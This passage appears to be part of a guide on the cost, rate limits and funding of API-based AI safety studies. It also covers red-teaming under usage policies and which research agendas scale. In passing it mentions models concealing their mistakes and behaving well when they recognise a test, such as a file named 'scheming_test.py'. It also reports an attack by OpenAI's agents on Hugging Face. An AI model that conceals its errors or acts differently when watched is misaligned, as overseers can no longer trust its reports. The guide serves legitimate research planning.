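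| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit purchases | $5,000 | 200 million input tokens | 1.5 |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit purchases | $200,000 | 15 billion input tokens | 0.02 |
| Google Tier 1 | Linked billing account | $250 | 5 million tokens | 60 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since first payment | $2,000 | 500 million tokens | 0.6 |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | 1 billion tokens | 0.3 |

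A group with money can get past OpenAI's low caps quickly, because buying $500 of credits automatically moves it to a cap of $200,000. As recently as September, OpenAI had five paid tiers. The lowest had a cap of $100 a month, and the highest required $1,000 in payments. A higher tier doesn't guarantee access to every model, because OpenAI decides access separately.

OpenAI has a single token limit instead of separate ones for input and output. For Astra models, it is 1 million tokens per minute on Build, 4 million on Launch and 40 million on Grow. Each call counts as the estimated prompt length or the maximum reply length the program requests, whichever is larger. A researcher who allows replies of up to 4,000 tokens can make 250 of the sweep's calls a minute on Build and finish in about 13 hours. If she allows 16,000 tokens, the same sweep takes about 53 hours, even if the actual replies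 are no longer than before. A lower maximum speeds up the sweep but cuts off replies that need a lot of hidden reasoning. Anthropic counts only the output the model actually produces, so its customers can set a high maximum without slowing the sweep.

Google introduced its monthly caps in March 2026. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced that they would apply across each billing account. Google also limits how much some accounts can spend in any 10 minutes, to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on the higher tiers. At December prices, running the sweep's target calls on Gemini 4 Argon would cost $4,400, the same as on Opus 5.5, and would take at least 3.7 hours at the $200 limit. A new customer on Tier 1 would need more than 17 months under the $250 monthly cap, but could reach a higher tier by paying Google and waiting the required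 number of days.

OpenAI limits its batch queue by tokens and Anthropic limits its queue by requests, a difference that matters most for studies with very short or very long prompts. OpenAI's Build queue holds only 2,000 of the sweep's 1,500-token prompts, so the researcher would have to submit the sweep in 100 rounds. That would take about four days if each round took an hour and 100 days if each took the full 24 hours. The last turn of a 40-turn conversation contains 40,000 input tokens, so the same queue holds only 75 prompts of that length. Anthropic counts these as 75 of the 200,000 requests its queue allows.

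On the highest tiers, OpenAI's queue holds more short prompts than Anthropic's. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies takes 3 million calls, or 4.5 billion input tokens at 1,500 tokens per call. All 3 million calls fit in OpenAI's Grow queue at once, but they would fill Anthropic's Scale queue six times. OpenAI also counts background requests with completion times of two or eight hours toward the queue limit, so a group can't use them to avoid it.

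### Buying through a cloud company

Some cloud companies sell the same models with separate quotas, but Claude Platform on AWS does not have them. Amazon handles the billing, and according to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic manages the limits. Anthropic applies the same monthly caps there as on its own API. New customers begin on the Start tier and move up as they build a history of paid invoices.

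Amazon Bedrock, a different AWS service, does have its own quotas. Amazon sets them for each AWS account and may vary them by region or payment history. On one of Bedrock's interfaces, each output token from GPT-6 Astra uses ten tokens of quota, so one of the sweep's 2,300-token target calls would use 9,500 tokens of quota. A researcher needs to make this conversion before comparing Bedrock's limits with OpenAI's.

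Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sets its own quotas for OpenAI's models, and these quotas vary by subscription type. In December 2025, Microsoft listed a batch quota for GPT-5 of 5 billion tokens for enterprise customers, 200 million by default and 50 million for customers who paid monthly by credit card. Student and free-trial accounts had no batch quota. A student with free cloud credit may therefore still need to use a supervisor's or university's subscription.

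A group that uses two services at once should send the same mix of prompts and conditions to each. If all the calls with one system prompt went through Azure and the rest through OpenAI, any difference between the services would look like an effect of the prompt.

### Setting lower limits for agents

Providers also let customers set their own spending limits, which can help keep research agents within a budget. Anthropic's customers can divide their account into workspaces and limit spending in each one. It is safer for a group to give its agents a separate workspace, because a limit on the default workspace may not cover some kinds of use, including Anthropic's hosted agent sessions.

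OpenAI offers both alerts, which send a message but let calls continue, and hard limits, which stop them. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, automatic credit purchases are on by default when a customer sets up an account, so a group that wants its prepaid balance to act as a limit has to turn them off. Google's project caps take effect about 10 minutes late, and the customer pays for anything spent in that time. An account limited to $200 per 10 minutes could therefore exceed its cap by about $200.

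### Recognising errors

When an account exceeds a limit, the API usually returns a 429 error. This can mean that the program should wait a few seconds or that it can't continue until next month. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* therefore advises customers to check the error details before they retry.

| Cause | Error from Anthropic | Error from OpenAI | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
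| Too many requests or tokens per minute | 429, normally with a retry time | 429, often with a retry time | Wait at least that long |
| Traffic grew too quickly | 429, `ramp_limit_exceeded` | 429, `slow_down` | Slow down, then increase gradually |
| Provider's monthly cap | 429, `enforced_spend_limit_reached`, no retry time | 429, `organization_usage_limit_exceeded` | Stop and request a higher limit |
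| Customer's own spending limit | 400, `invalid_request_error` | 429, `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` or `project_spend_limit_exceeded` | Stop, then raise the limit or wait for the reset |

When a temporary error doesn't come with a retry time, OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, in which the program waits briefly after the first failure and longer after each later one. A small random delay is added so that parallel calls don't all retry at once. Failed calls count toward OpenAI's rate limits, so a program that retries constantly can prolong the problem. OpenAI's own software already retries some errors, and a researcher who adds her own retries may multiply them by accident.

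A program can also give up on a call too soon. If it waits one second after the first failure, doubles the wait after each later one and stops after six attempts, it gives up after about half a minute. It should then put the call back in the queue instead of dropping it. If it gets a spending-cap error, it should stop the whole sweep. Otherwise, after reaching the Start cap at 22,700 calls, it could try the other 177,300 and record every one as failed.

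### Missing replies and biased results

Missing replies shrink the sample, but they do more harm when they cluster in one condition. Sending calls in random order, the earlier precaution against running out of money, also helps when a sweep reaches a spending cap, because it spreads the missing replies across conditions. It doesn't help if a call's failure depends on the reply it would have returned.

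Suppose half the replies under one system prompt are long, and the model conceals its mistakes in 30% of the long replies and 10% of the short ones. The true rate of concealment is 20%. If the maximum reply length cuts off 40% of the long replies and the researcher discards them, the measured rate falls to 17.5%. Another system prompt with the same true rate but no discarded replies would appear to cause 2.5 percentage points more concealment.

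Retrying the cut-off replies doesn't remove this bias. The model writes a new reply each time, and a short one is more likely to fit, so retrying until every call succeeds also produces a rate of 17.5%. The researcher should set the length limit high enough for long replies in the pilot. If it is still too low, she needs to raise it and rerun all the samples for the affected prompts, including the ones that fitted. Calls that the API refused because of a rate limit are safe to retry, since the model hadn't begun to answer.

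Before a sweep, the program should save a list of every planned call, with its scenario, wording, system prompt and sample number. It should mark a call as complete only after saving the whole reply, and record the time and error code of each failure. The researcher can then restart an interrupted sweep without paying again for finished calls. After the sweep, she should compare the planned and completed numbers of calls and judge verdicts for each system prompt and each scenario.

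She also needs to check how the analysis treats blank replies. If 3% of replies are blank and the judge marks them as honest, a true dishonesty rate of 20% is measured as 19.4%. Giving failed calls a separate label avoids this and keeps the program from counting API errors as refusals.

The published results should list, by condition, any calls that still have no reply. The researcher can estimate how much these could matter by assuming the worst case. If 2% are missing from each of two conditions with rates near 50%, the missing replies could change the difference by as much as two percentage points, enough to create or hide the effect the sweep was designed to detect.

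Tests for very rare behaviour can tolerate far fewer failed calls. A behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would appear about three times in 3 million. If 300 calls failed and those three cases were among them, the test would miss the behaviour, even though 99.99% of the calls had succeeded.

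## Getting research credits and other funding

Anthropic and OpenAI give outside safety researchers free API credits, but usually no more than $1,000 at a time. At batch prices, $1,000 covers about a third of the 200,000-call sweep. A group that wants to run the whole study, including the agents, has to pay the rest itself or find a grant. Several of the larger grant programmes of the past two years have closed.

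### Credits from the developers

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. Successful applicants get $1,000 for API use of Anthropic's standard public models, and the company approves more only in rare cases. It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month. It says it receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a week, and it replies only to those it approves. Anthropic advises a research programme with many members to apply through one account and share the credits, so ten researchers may get $100 each.

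The programme used to be less formal. In May 2024, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, researchers applied by emailing two or three sentences about their plans, and Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days. Anthropic substantially revised the programme that July.

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for research on the responsible deployment of AI, its risks and its effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or be nonprofits that do research, so an unaffiliated researcher has to find a host first. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants usually get their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. Someone who applies in early April might not get credits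 until mid-August. By then OpenAI may have replaced the model in the proposal, so it's safer to base the proposal on a research question than on one version of GPT.

OpenAI's credits expire after a year, and it doesn't extend or renew them. A group that needs more has to submit a new application and describe its progress. Researchers who change universities can't take their credits with them.

The FAQ also offers a likely remedy for the grant holder described earlier, who had credits but was stuck on OpenAI's free tier. OpenAI tells researchers in this position to register a payment card, which makes them eligible for higher rate limits. It places a temporary $5 hold on the card but charges the calls to the credits.

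Google's offer may better suit a group that needs higher rate limits. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes the Gemini Academic Program, through which faculty, staff and PhD students can apply for higher rate limits as well as API credits. Google doesn't advertise a standard amount. A copy of Google's documentation that Tech Dev Notes published in June 2026 still listed the programme. The programme is for academics, so a nonprofit or an independent researcher may not qualify.

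Thinking Machines Lab, a newer developer, offers much more in credits, but for training open-weight models. In August 2026, its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invited applications for up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's training service. One suggested project is to study when training a model on a narrow harmful task makes it misbehave more widely. Tinker credits can't pay for replies from Claude or GPT, so they don't help with a study of those models.

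### What $1,000 buys

The table uses the token counts and prices from the earlier examples. The model under study is Claude Opus 5.5 in every row except the third.

| Use of the money | Cost of each | Number for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded replies at list price | 2.9 cents | 34,500 |
| Graded replies in batches | 1.45 cents | 69,000 |
| False-claims experiments on Claude Fable 5.2 | $43.18 | 23 |
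| Pilots of 200 graded replies, in batches | $2.90 | 344 |
| Conversations of 40 turns, with caching | 76 cents | 1,320 |
| Hours of a research agent's time | $4 | 250 |

This is a useful sum for a careful human researcher. If the calls are independent, 69,000 graded replies are enough to test three times for a two-point difference between system prompts. The same number would be enough to rule out, in two separate tests, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Ruling out a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies would take 44 such grants, even at batch prices.

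In an automated study, $1,000 buys much less. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, which leaves $40 for the experiments they design. A group with this budget would do better to run one agent for a day, at about $96, and spend the rest on replies.

A group that wins both grants can get more from them by spending the Anthropic credits on replies from Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI credits on grading. At batch prices, Anthropic's $1,000 buys about 91,000 replies. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same list price as Claude Sonnet 5.5, so grading those replies with it would use about $320 of the OpenAI credits if the token counts were the same. The group would complete 45% of the sweep and have $680 in OpenAI credits left.

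Writing the application also takes time. A proposal with a one in ten chance of winning $1,000 is worth $100 on average, or 40 minutes of a researcher's time at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI tells applicants their odds, but Anthropic gets thousands of applications a month for its credits, so it makes sense for a group to reuse a proposal it has already written for something else.

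### Larger offers for other purposes

Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced credits of up to $50,000 per project through its AI for Science program, 50 times the usual safety grant. The previous maximum was $20,000 over six months. The program supports people who use Claude to study other subjects, such as proteins or mathematics. Anthropic now says that any researcher may apply, and its earlier terms included computer science. A safety group could therefore ask whether its project qualifies, but it shouldn't count on the credits in its budget.

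Recipients also accept more conditions than customers do. Under the rules Anthropic updated in August 2026, they take part in surveys and interviews and let Anthropic use their names and photographs in its advertising, where the law allows. Anthropic screens every application for biosecurity risks and can cancel the programme at its discretion.

OpenAI has promised 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access through 2027. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reports that each will get a year of roughly what a $200-a-month Pro account provides, and can invite four collaborators. That is worth $2,400 at the subscription price, more than twice the largest standard safety grant. But the offer covers the chat product, which can't run a sweep of 200,000 calls, and OpenAI aims it at mathematics and the sciences. Axios points out that it doesn't help people who study AI itself and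 want access to the models' weights and training data.

Anthropic is also giving scientists 10,000 free subscription seats for a year and offering a higher-usage version for $15 a month. The head of a lab at an academic or nonprofit institution has to register. Within the plan's limits and terms, either subscription could save a safety group some money on reading papers and writing code.

### Fellowships and grants

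The Anthropic Fellows Program comes closest to paying for a large automated study in full. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 a month for computing over four months, or about $60,000 in total, which would pay for 20 standing sweeps at batch prices. Fellows also receive $3,850 a week to live on, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The programme has grown from a pilot for 10 to 15 people to more than 200 fellows since early 2025.

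Anthropic's fellowship supports individuals, so an existing group can't use it to fund a study it has already designed. Anthropic's mentors propose projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among them and develop them with the mentor. Fellows aren't Anthropic employees, and over 65% have published their work, but more than 35% of past fellows later joined the company full time. A group that wants to check Anthropic's claims independently needs other funding.

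The largest government programme was the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the offer included £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

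The first round of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funded more than 60 projects, at an average of roughly £450,000 each. Any university, nonprofit, start-up or independent team in the world could apply, and support could include API credits. The government expected to hold a second round, but the institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to make other academic grants.

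Grants on this scale come slowly. The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and planned to announce decisions in November, but the government announced the first awards on 20 February 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, the institute also pays monthly in arrears, after the group reports on its milestones. A small nonprofit would have to pay a $5,800 API bill first and claim the money back, unless it persuaded the institute to make an exception.

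Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has treated API bills as an ordinary research expense. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals*, it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research and offered quicker decisions on some requests for API and computing funds. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could expect a reply within two weeks. Some of the 21 research areas suited sampling-only access well, including one on whether models have stable preferences and which rules they will break. Coefficient Giving closed the call in April 2025, apart from a short period for late applicants.

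Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and that it now gives substantially more. Its newest call, Project Tailwind, is for people who want to found new organisations and offers up to $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. That is far more than a group needs for a sweep, but a team that wanted to run automated safety studies permanently could apply.

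Smaller funders suit a $7,595 study better. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists a fund, begun in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, that gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000, though it is currently in transition. The bulletin also lists Manifund, a platform where individual grantmakers decide for themselves, sometimes within days. That speed can matter more than the size of the grant when a developer may replace the model being studied in a few months.

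Two other recent calls were open to individuals. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* favoured projects in which AI does most of the work, which fits automated research, but gave priority to people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Lightcone Commons, a new platform through which donors coordinate their grants, asks applicants only four questions. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, one of the first round's evaluators, expected the round to distribute about $20 million.

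| Route | Amount | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $60,000 for computing, plus a stipend | January deadline passed on 18 October; applications continue |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Closed |
| Project Tailwind | Up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation | Launched in 2026, for founders |
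| Foresight Institute | Usually $30,000 to $100,000 | Closed on 31 October |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million across the first round | Second round due to finish in January 2027 |
| Manifund | Varies | Can decide within days |

Public computing schemes are less useful for this kind of study because most of them provide time on chips, which a group can use to run an open-weight model but not a closed one. One exception was the US government's National AI Research Resource pilot, launched in January 2024, to which OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impact. A group would need to check whether any of these credits remain. Google separately offers research credits for its cloud products under its *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, and an applicant would need to ask whether they cover calls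 to Gemini.

Newer public money is mostly going to other sciences. National Compute, a start-up that pools computing capacity, plans to donate $100 million in credits to the Genesis Mission, a US programme that uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to Politico, as cited in Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*.

A university can also try to negotiate a lower price. Anthropic's *Pricing* says academic and research discounts may be available but gives no rate. At list prices, a 20% discount would save $1,160 on the standing sweep and batch processing would save $2,900, so the group should ask whether it can combine them.

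### Red-teaming and the usage policies

Both companies hold recipients of free credits to the same usage policies as other customers. This mostly affects red-teaming, in which researchers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Anthropic says its enforcement staff will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach the company's thresholds for violations.

Research agents make this more likely. A person who tests jailbreaks by hand might send a few dozen suspicious prompts in a day, while an agent can send thousands in an hour. Anthropic assesses the activity of the whole organisation, so one red-teaming agent could put a department's other studies at risk. A group that repeated the tail-risk experiment by Angell and colleagues on a closed model would send over three million harmful requests, and might lose its account long before spending the $91,000. The sweep on concealed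 mistakes carries much less risk, since a scenario about a spreadsheet error contains no harmful request.

Anthropic offers two other routes. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, and if it succeeds, Anthropic labels their account as exempt. Those who study jailbreaks can apply to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which pays for reports of weaknesses. OpenAI lets researchers appeal if they believe it has suspended them by mistake. They can appeal only after they have lost access, so it helps to have a research plan and a log of prompts ready to send.

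In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked AI developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for this work. The technical safe harbor is harder to design because someone planning misuse could also claim to be a researcher. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could commit to a transparent appeals process. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

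The results so far are modest. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI red-teaming from the federal ban on bypassing technical protections, partly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms rather than from that law. If so, changing the law would have done little about suspended accounts. Longpre and many of the same colleagues called for safe harbors again in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Anthropic's exemption for collaborators and OpenAI's appeals each resemble part of the technical safe harbor, but the company makes the decision in both cases. The proposal would have let an outside body vouch for the researcher.

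### Depending on the company under study

Longpre and colleagues also argued that the developers' own access programmes were a poor substitute for independent access because they were too small, represented too few people and were not free of the companies' interests. Anthropic, for example, funds the topics it considers important and gives rejected applicants no reasons, so outsiders could not tell if it turned down critical projects more often than friendly ones. A researcher who hopes for a second grant may also choose a milder question without being asked. OpenAI directs applicants to its sharing and publication policy, which has encouraged researchers to publish but has also asked them to report security problems to the company promptly.

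Most sampling studies don't need a developer's approval, because researchers can open an account and buy credits straight away, as Anthropic repeatedly tells applicants. The usual grant is worth $1,000, which a group with any other funder can replace. That is harder for a student with no budget, and OpenAI says it particularly wants to help researchers with few resources. Researchers can't buy a red-teaming exemption at all, so a company that wanted to discourage an unwelcome study could do far more by refusing an exemption than by refusing $1,000.

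Outside money is also partly tied to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic support the Alignment Project, whose first-round rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria. The nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. thezvi also expects new donors to include people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Until they sell their shares, these donors have a financial stake in the results of safety studies.

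Some evaluators deal with this by disclosing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free model access and computing credits. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. A group with research credits could do the same in a few sentences, stating the amount, which company gave them, any exemption or raised limit on the account, and whether the company saw the paper before publication.

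## Judging which research agendas can scale at a given budget

A developer's standard grant is worth $1,000, while outside grants run from a few thousand dollars to several hundred thousand. A group with 200 times the money can buy 200 times as many replies, but it may not learn much more. Some claims need millions of samples, while others need better scenarios or people who can interpret the replies, and more API calls won't supply either. A group can ask four questions before it applies for money to find out which kind of study it has.

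### Four questions

Batching API calls halves their price, but a group can batch them only if it can write every prompt before it sees any reply. A study made up of conversations has to rely on caching instead.

The number of samples a study needs depends on its claim. One confirmed case is enough to show that a behaviour exists. Detecting a two-percentage-point difference takes about 9,800 independent replies per condition, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million.

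Whether a study can scale depends partly on how many developers' models it has to cover. A claim about Claude Opus 5.5 requires testing only that model, but a claim about language models in general requires testing several. Each extra developer adds a bill, an account with its own caps, a pilot and a set of human labels. The study needs new labels because a judge model may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's.

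A research agenda is easier to scale on a given budget if a machine can grade the results. A program can check multiple-choice answers for free. A judge model costs about a third of a cent per verdict at batch prices, once people have checked that it is reliable. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers, a minute of a person's reading costs $2.50, as much as about 170 graded replies. If people have to read every result, their time limits the size of the study.

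### Seven agendas at three budgets

The table below applies these questions to seven kinds of study. Each row gives the price of one modest study and the number of complete studies each budget would buy if all the money went on API calls. The model under study is Opus 5.5 except in the comparison across developers, and the prices include the batch discount wherever a study can use it.

The comparison across developers uses Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, with Gemini at its December price. At the standard token counts for all three, sending one prompt to each model and grading the replies costs 6.55 cents in total.

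In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker model reads the arguments and picks one. Researchers hope that a weak judge can assess an expert's argument more easily when another expert attacks it. The models in this row have had no training in debate because API customers can't provide it. A debate of six speeches costs about 8 cents if each speech takes 800 tokens, reasoning included, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the judge. With 1,250 questions, a group could detect a rise in the judge's accuracy from 70% without a debate to 75% with one.

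Studies of induced misbehaviour put the model in a fictional situation that tempts it to do something wrong. The prompt must include documents to make the situation believable, so the row's figure of 3.8 cents per graded reply is for an assumed prompt of 5,000 tokens and a reply of 2,000.

| Agenda | One study | Batches | Grader | $1,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
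| Repeated queries about preferences | 99,000 choices, one model ($396) | Yes | Program | 2 | 50 | 505 | Knowing what the choices mean |
| Sensitivity to wording | 40,000 replies, one model ($580) | Yes | Judge model | 1 | 34 | 344 | Varied scenarios |
| Comparison across developers | 9,800 replies from each of three models ($642) | Yes | Judge model | 1 | 31 | 311 | Equal conditions for each model |
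| Debate between untrained models | 1,250 debates, one model ($106) | In seven rounds | Program, with known answers | 9 | 188 | 1,882 | Hard questions with known answers |
| Misbehaviour induced by prompts | 10,000 replies, one model ($380) | Yes | Judge model | 2 | 52 | 526 | Believable scenarios |
| Multi-turn audits | 770 conversations, one model ($939) | No | Judge model and people | 1 | 21 | 212 | People to read transcripts |
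| Searches for rare behaviour | 3 million replies, one model ($43,500) | Yes | Judge model | 0 | 0 | 4 | Price |

The search for rare behaviour is the only agenda for which price is the binding limit at all three budgets. A smaller budget still buys a weaker claim. If the behaviour never appears in the sample, $1,000 is enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 23,000, and $20,000 is enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 460,000.

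In the study of wording, another $580 is better spent on new scenarios than on the same 200. Research agents can write the new scenarios, but a person would still need to decide what to cover, because the agents may otherwise settle on a few similar ideas.

The comparison across developers is easier to pay for than it looks because the bill is split among three companies. One study stays under the monthly cap of each company's lowest standard tier, though researchers would have to submit the batches to OpenAI and Google in several rounds. Treating the models equally is harder because reasoning effort settings don't match exactly across models and each developer has its own safeguards.

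A group that spent $200,000 on debates would need more than two million questions to avoid repeating any. The researchers would have to know the answer to each question, and the judge would have to find it hard to answer alone. Even then, the results would only show how ordinary models argue. A model trained to win debates might argue quite differently, and to study one, the group would have to train an open-weight model.

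The table leaves out the cost of research agents, which alone could use up the smallest budget. A group spending $20,000 would also need a higher monthly cap than Anthropic's two lower tiers allow.

### Surveying a model's preferences

Suppose a group wants to know how Opus 5.5 ranks 100 outcomes, such as helping with a certain kind of task or ending an abusive conversation. The 100 outcomes make 4,950 pairs. The model may favour whichever option comes first, so the group asks about each pair ten times in each order, for a total of 99,000 choices. If each choice uses 500 input tokens and 300 output tokens, including reasoning, it costs 0.4 cents in a batch, and the whole survey costs $396.

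The survey does well on all four questions. The group can write every prompt in advance, a program can read the chosen letter, and one model is enough if the claim is about Opus. The model chooses 20 times within each pair, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to conclude much about a single pair. But each outcome appears in 1,980 choices, so its overall win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the choices are independent.

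For $1,000, the group can run the survey twice with different wordings and check whether the ranking stays the same. For $20,000, it can use ten wordings under each of five system prompts. For $200,000, it can repeat that design on ten models if each model costs as much as Opus.

After the first $20,000, more spending does little to test the claim about Opus. If the ranking stayed the same across all 50 versions, that would show that the model answers consistently, but not whether it acts on those answers or whether it is repeating opinions that were common in its training data. The group could test whether the model acts on its answers by offering it a real choice between tasks. That experiment might need only a few thousand calls, but someone would have to think of a choice that the model had a reason to care about.

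### Auditing a model over many turns

In a multi-turn audit, one model plays a user to elicit bad behaviour from another. With caching, a 40-turn conversation costs 76 cents for Opus 5.5 as the target. Using Sonnet 5.5 as the user, which rereads the same history, adds 38 cents, and having Sonnet judge the finished transcript adds about 8.5 cents, for a total of about $1.22 per audit.

Published costs for other long tasks are similar. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a post on Hugging Face, reports that 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, cost about $40,000. That is an average of $1.84 a run.

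The $1.22 doesn't include human reading. Suppose the judge flags one transcript in 20 and a researcher spends ten minutes on each flagged one, at a cost of $25 per transcript. That averages $1.25 per audit, slightly more than the API calls. The researcher should also read some unflagged transcripts to see what the judge missed, so the actual cost of reading is higher.

| Budget | Conversations | Flagged transcripts | Hours of reading | Smallest detectable difference between two conditions |
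|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 405 | 20 | 3 | 14 points |
| $20,000 | 8,100 | 405 | 67 | 3 points |
| $200,000 | 81,000 | 4,050 | 675 | 1 point |

The last column assumes independent conversations and rates near 50%. At the largest budget, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read the flagged transcripts. Several people could share the reading, but they would then have to check that they judge transcripts the same way.

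Agent tests are harder to shorten than lists of questions. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, researchers have cut the cost of running some question lists by a factor of 100 to 200 without much change to the ranking of models. For agents, the best known method keeps only tasks of middling difficulty and cuts the cost to between about 30% and 50% of the original.

Long runs also need repeating. The same post cites a test on which an agent succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run, but on only 25% of tasks in every one of eight runs. Repeating each of the leaderboard's runs eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Audits need repeated runs too. If an audit holds one conversation per scenario and the model misbehaves in a quarter of them, the researcher can't tell whether it always misbehaves in a quarter of the scenarios or sometimes misbehaves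 in all of them.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

A group can have enough money for its study and still be unable to get the data. The developers' access rules affect the seven agendas differently.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its non-public models, which it reserves for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". An outside group without such a partnership can't study a Claude model, or warn anyone about its problems, until Anthropic releases it. The group also can't compare a finished model with earlier versions from the same training run to see when a behaviour appeared. Anthropic gives no API access to researchers in countries where it doesn't yet offer Claude.

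Developers retire other models, which makes earlier results hard to check. Suppose one group reports that a model conceals 20% of its mistakes, and six months later another group measures 12% on its successor. Without the old model, the second group can't tell whether the developer improved the model or the first group made an error. Anthropic lets researchers request certain retired models through a form, but only in special cases and at standard API prices. It treats these requests separately from its free credits programme, so a group should expect to pay.

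Replicating a study on an older model can also cost more than running it on a current one. The sweep's 200,000 target calls would cost $16,500 at list price on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic still sells, compared with $4,400 on Opus 5.5. Publishing transcripts makes a group's work easier to check because others can regrade the replies, but transcripts don't let anyone test whether the model would give the same replies again. Including an open-weight model helps with that, because others can rerun it years later.

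Hidden reasoning causes most trouble in studies of induced misbehaviour, where a model may behave well in a fictional scenario because it recognised the test. Three of the agendas in the table (preferences, induced misbehaviour and audits) depend on knowing whether this happened. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe how a research agent could reveal a test, for example by naming a file `scheming_test.py`. The name would tell the target model that it was being tested for scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They consider a human researcher unlikely to make this mistake.

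A researcher who could see the model's full reasoning could search it for signs that the model had noticed the file name. For some models, OpenAI shows customers only a summary, which may omit those signs. She can still run the scenario with and without the suspicious name and compare the behaviour. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 3,100 replies, which would cost about $120. But she can test only the clues she suspects, and the scenario may contain others.

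The last limit is that the chosen model may not answer every request. The safeguards on Fable 5.2, for example, pass some requests to a less capable model. Suppose Fable conceals mistakes in 20% of replies and the substitute does so in 5%. If one wording of a prompt mentions a laboratory and the safeguards redirect 30% of its requests, the measured rate is 15.5%. If they redirect only 5% of requests with another wording, the measured rate is about 19.3%. The researcher would report a difference of almost four points between the wordings, even though Fable's own rate is the same for both.

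She can avoid this by leaving the substitute switched off and recording the flagged requests as blocked, but she still won't know how Fable would have responded to them. If 30% of the requests are blocked and Fable conceals mistakes in 20% of the rest, its true rate of concealment for that wording could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. Buying more replies doesn't narrow this range; only Anthropic can, by adjusting the safeguards on her account.

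### Is cost the real bottleneck?

Researchers disagree about whether the price of experiments is the main limit on work like this. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) combined archived API prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering. They found that the cost of running these benchmarks had stayed level or risen, even though the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen quickly. They argue that this burdens small academic groups, especially those that need to test many models or use several benchmarks.

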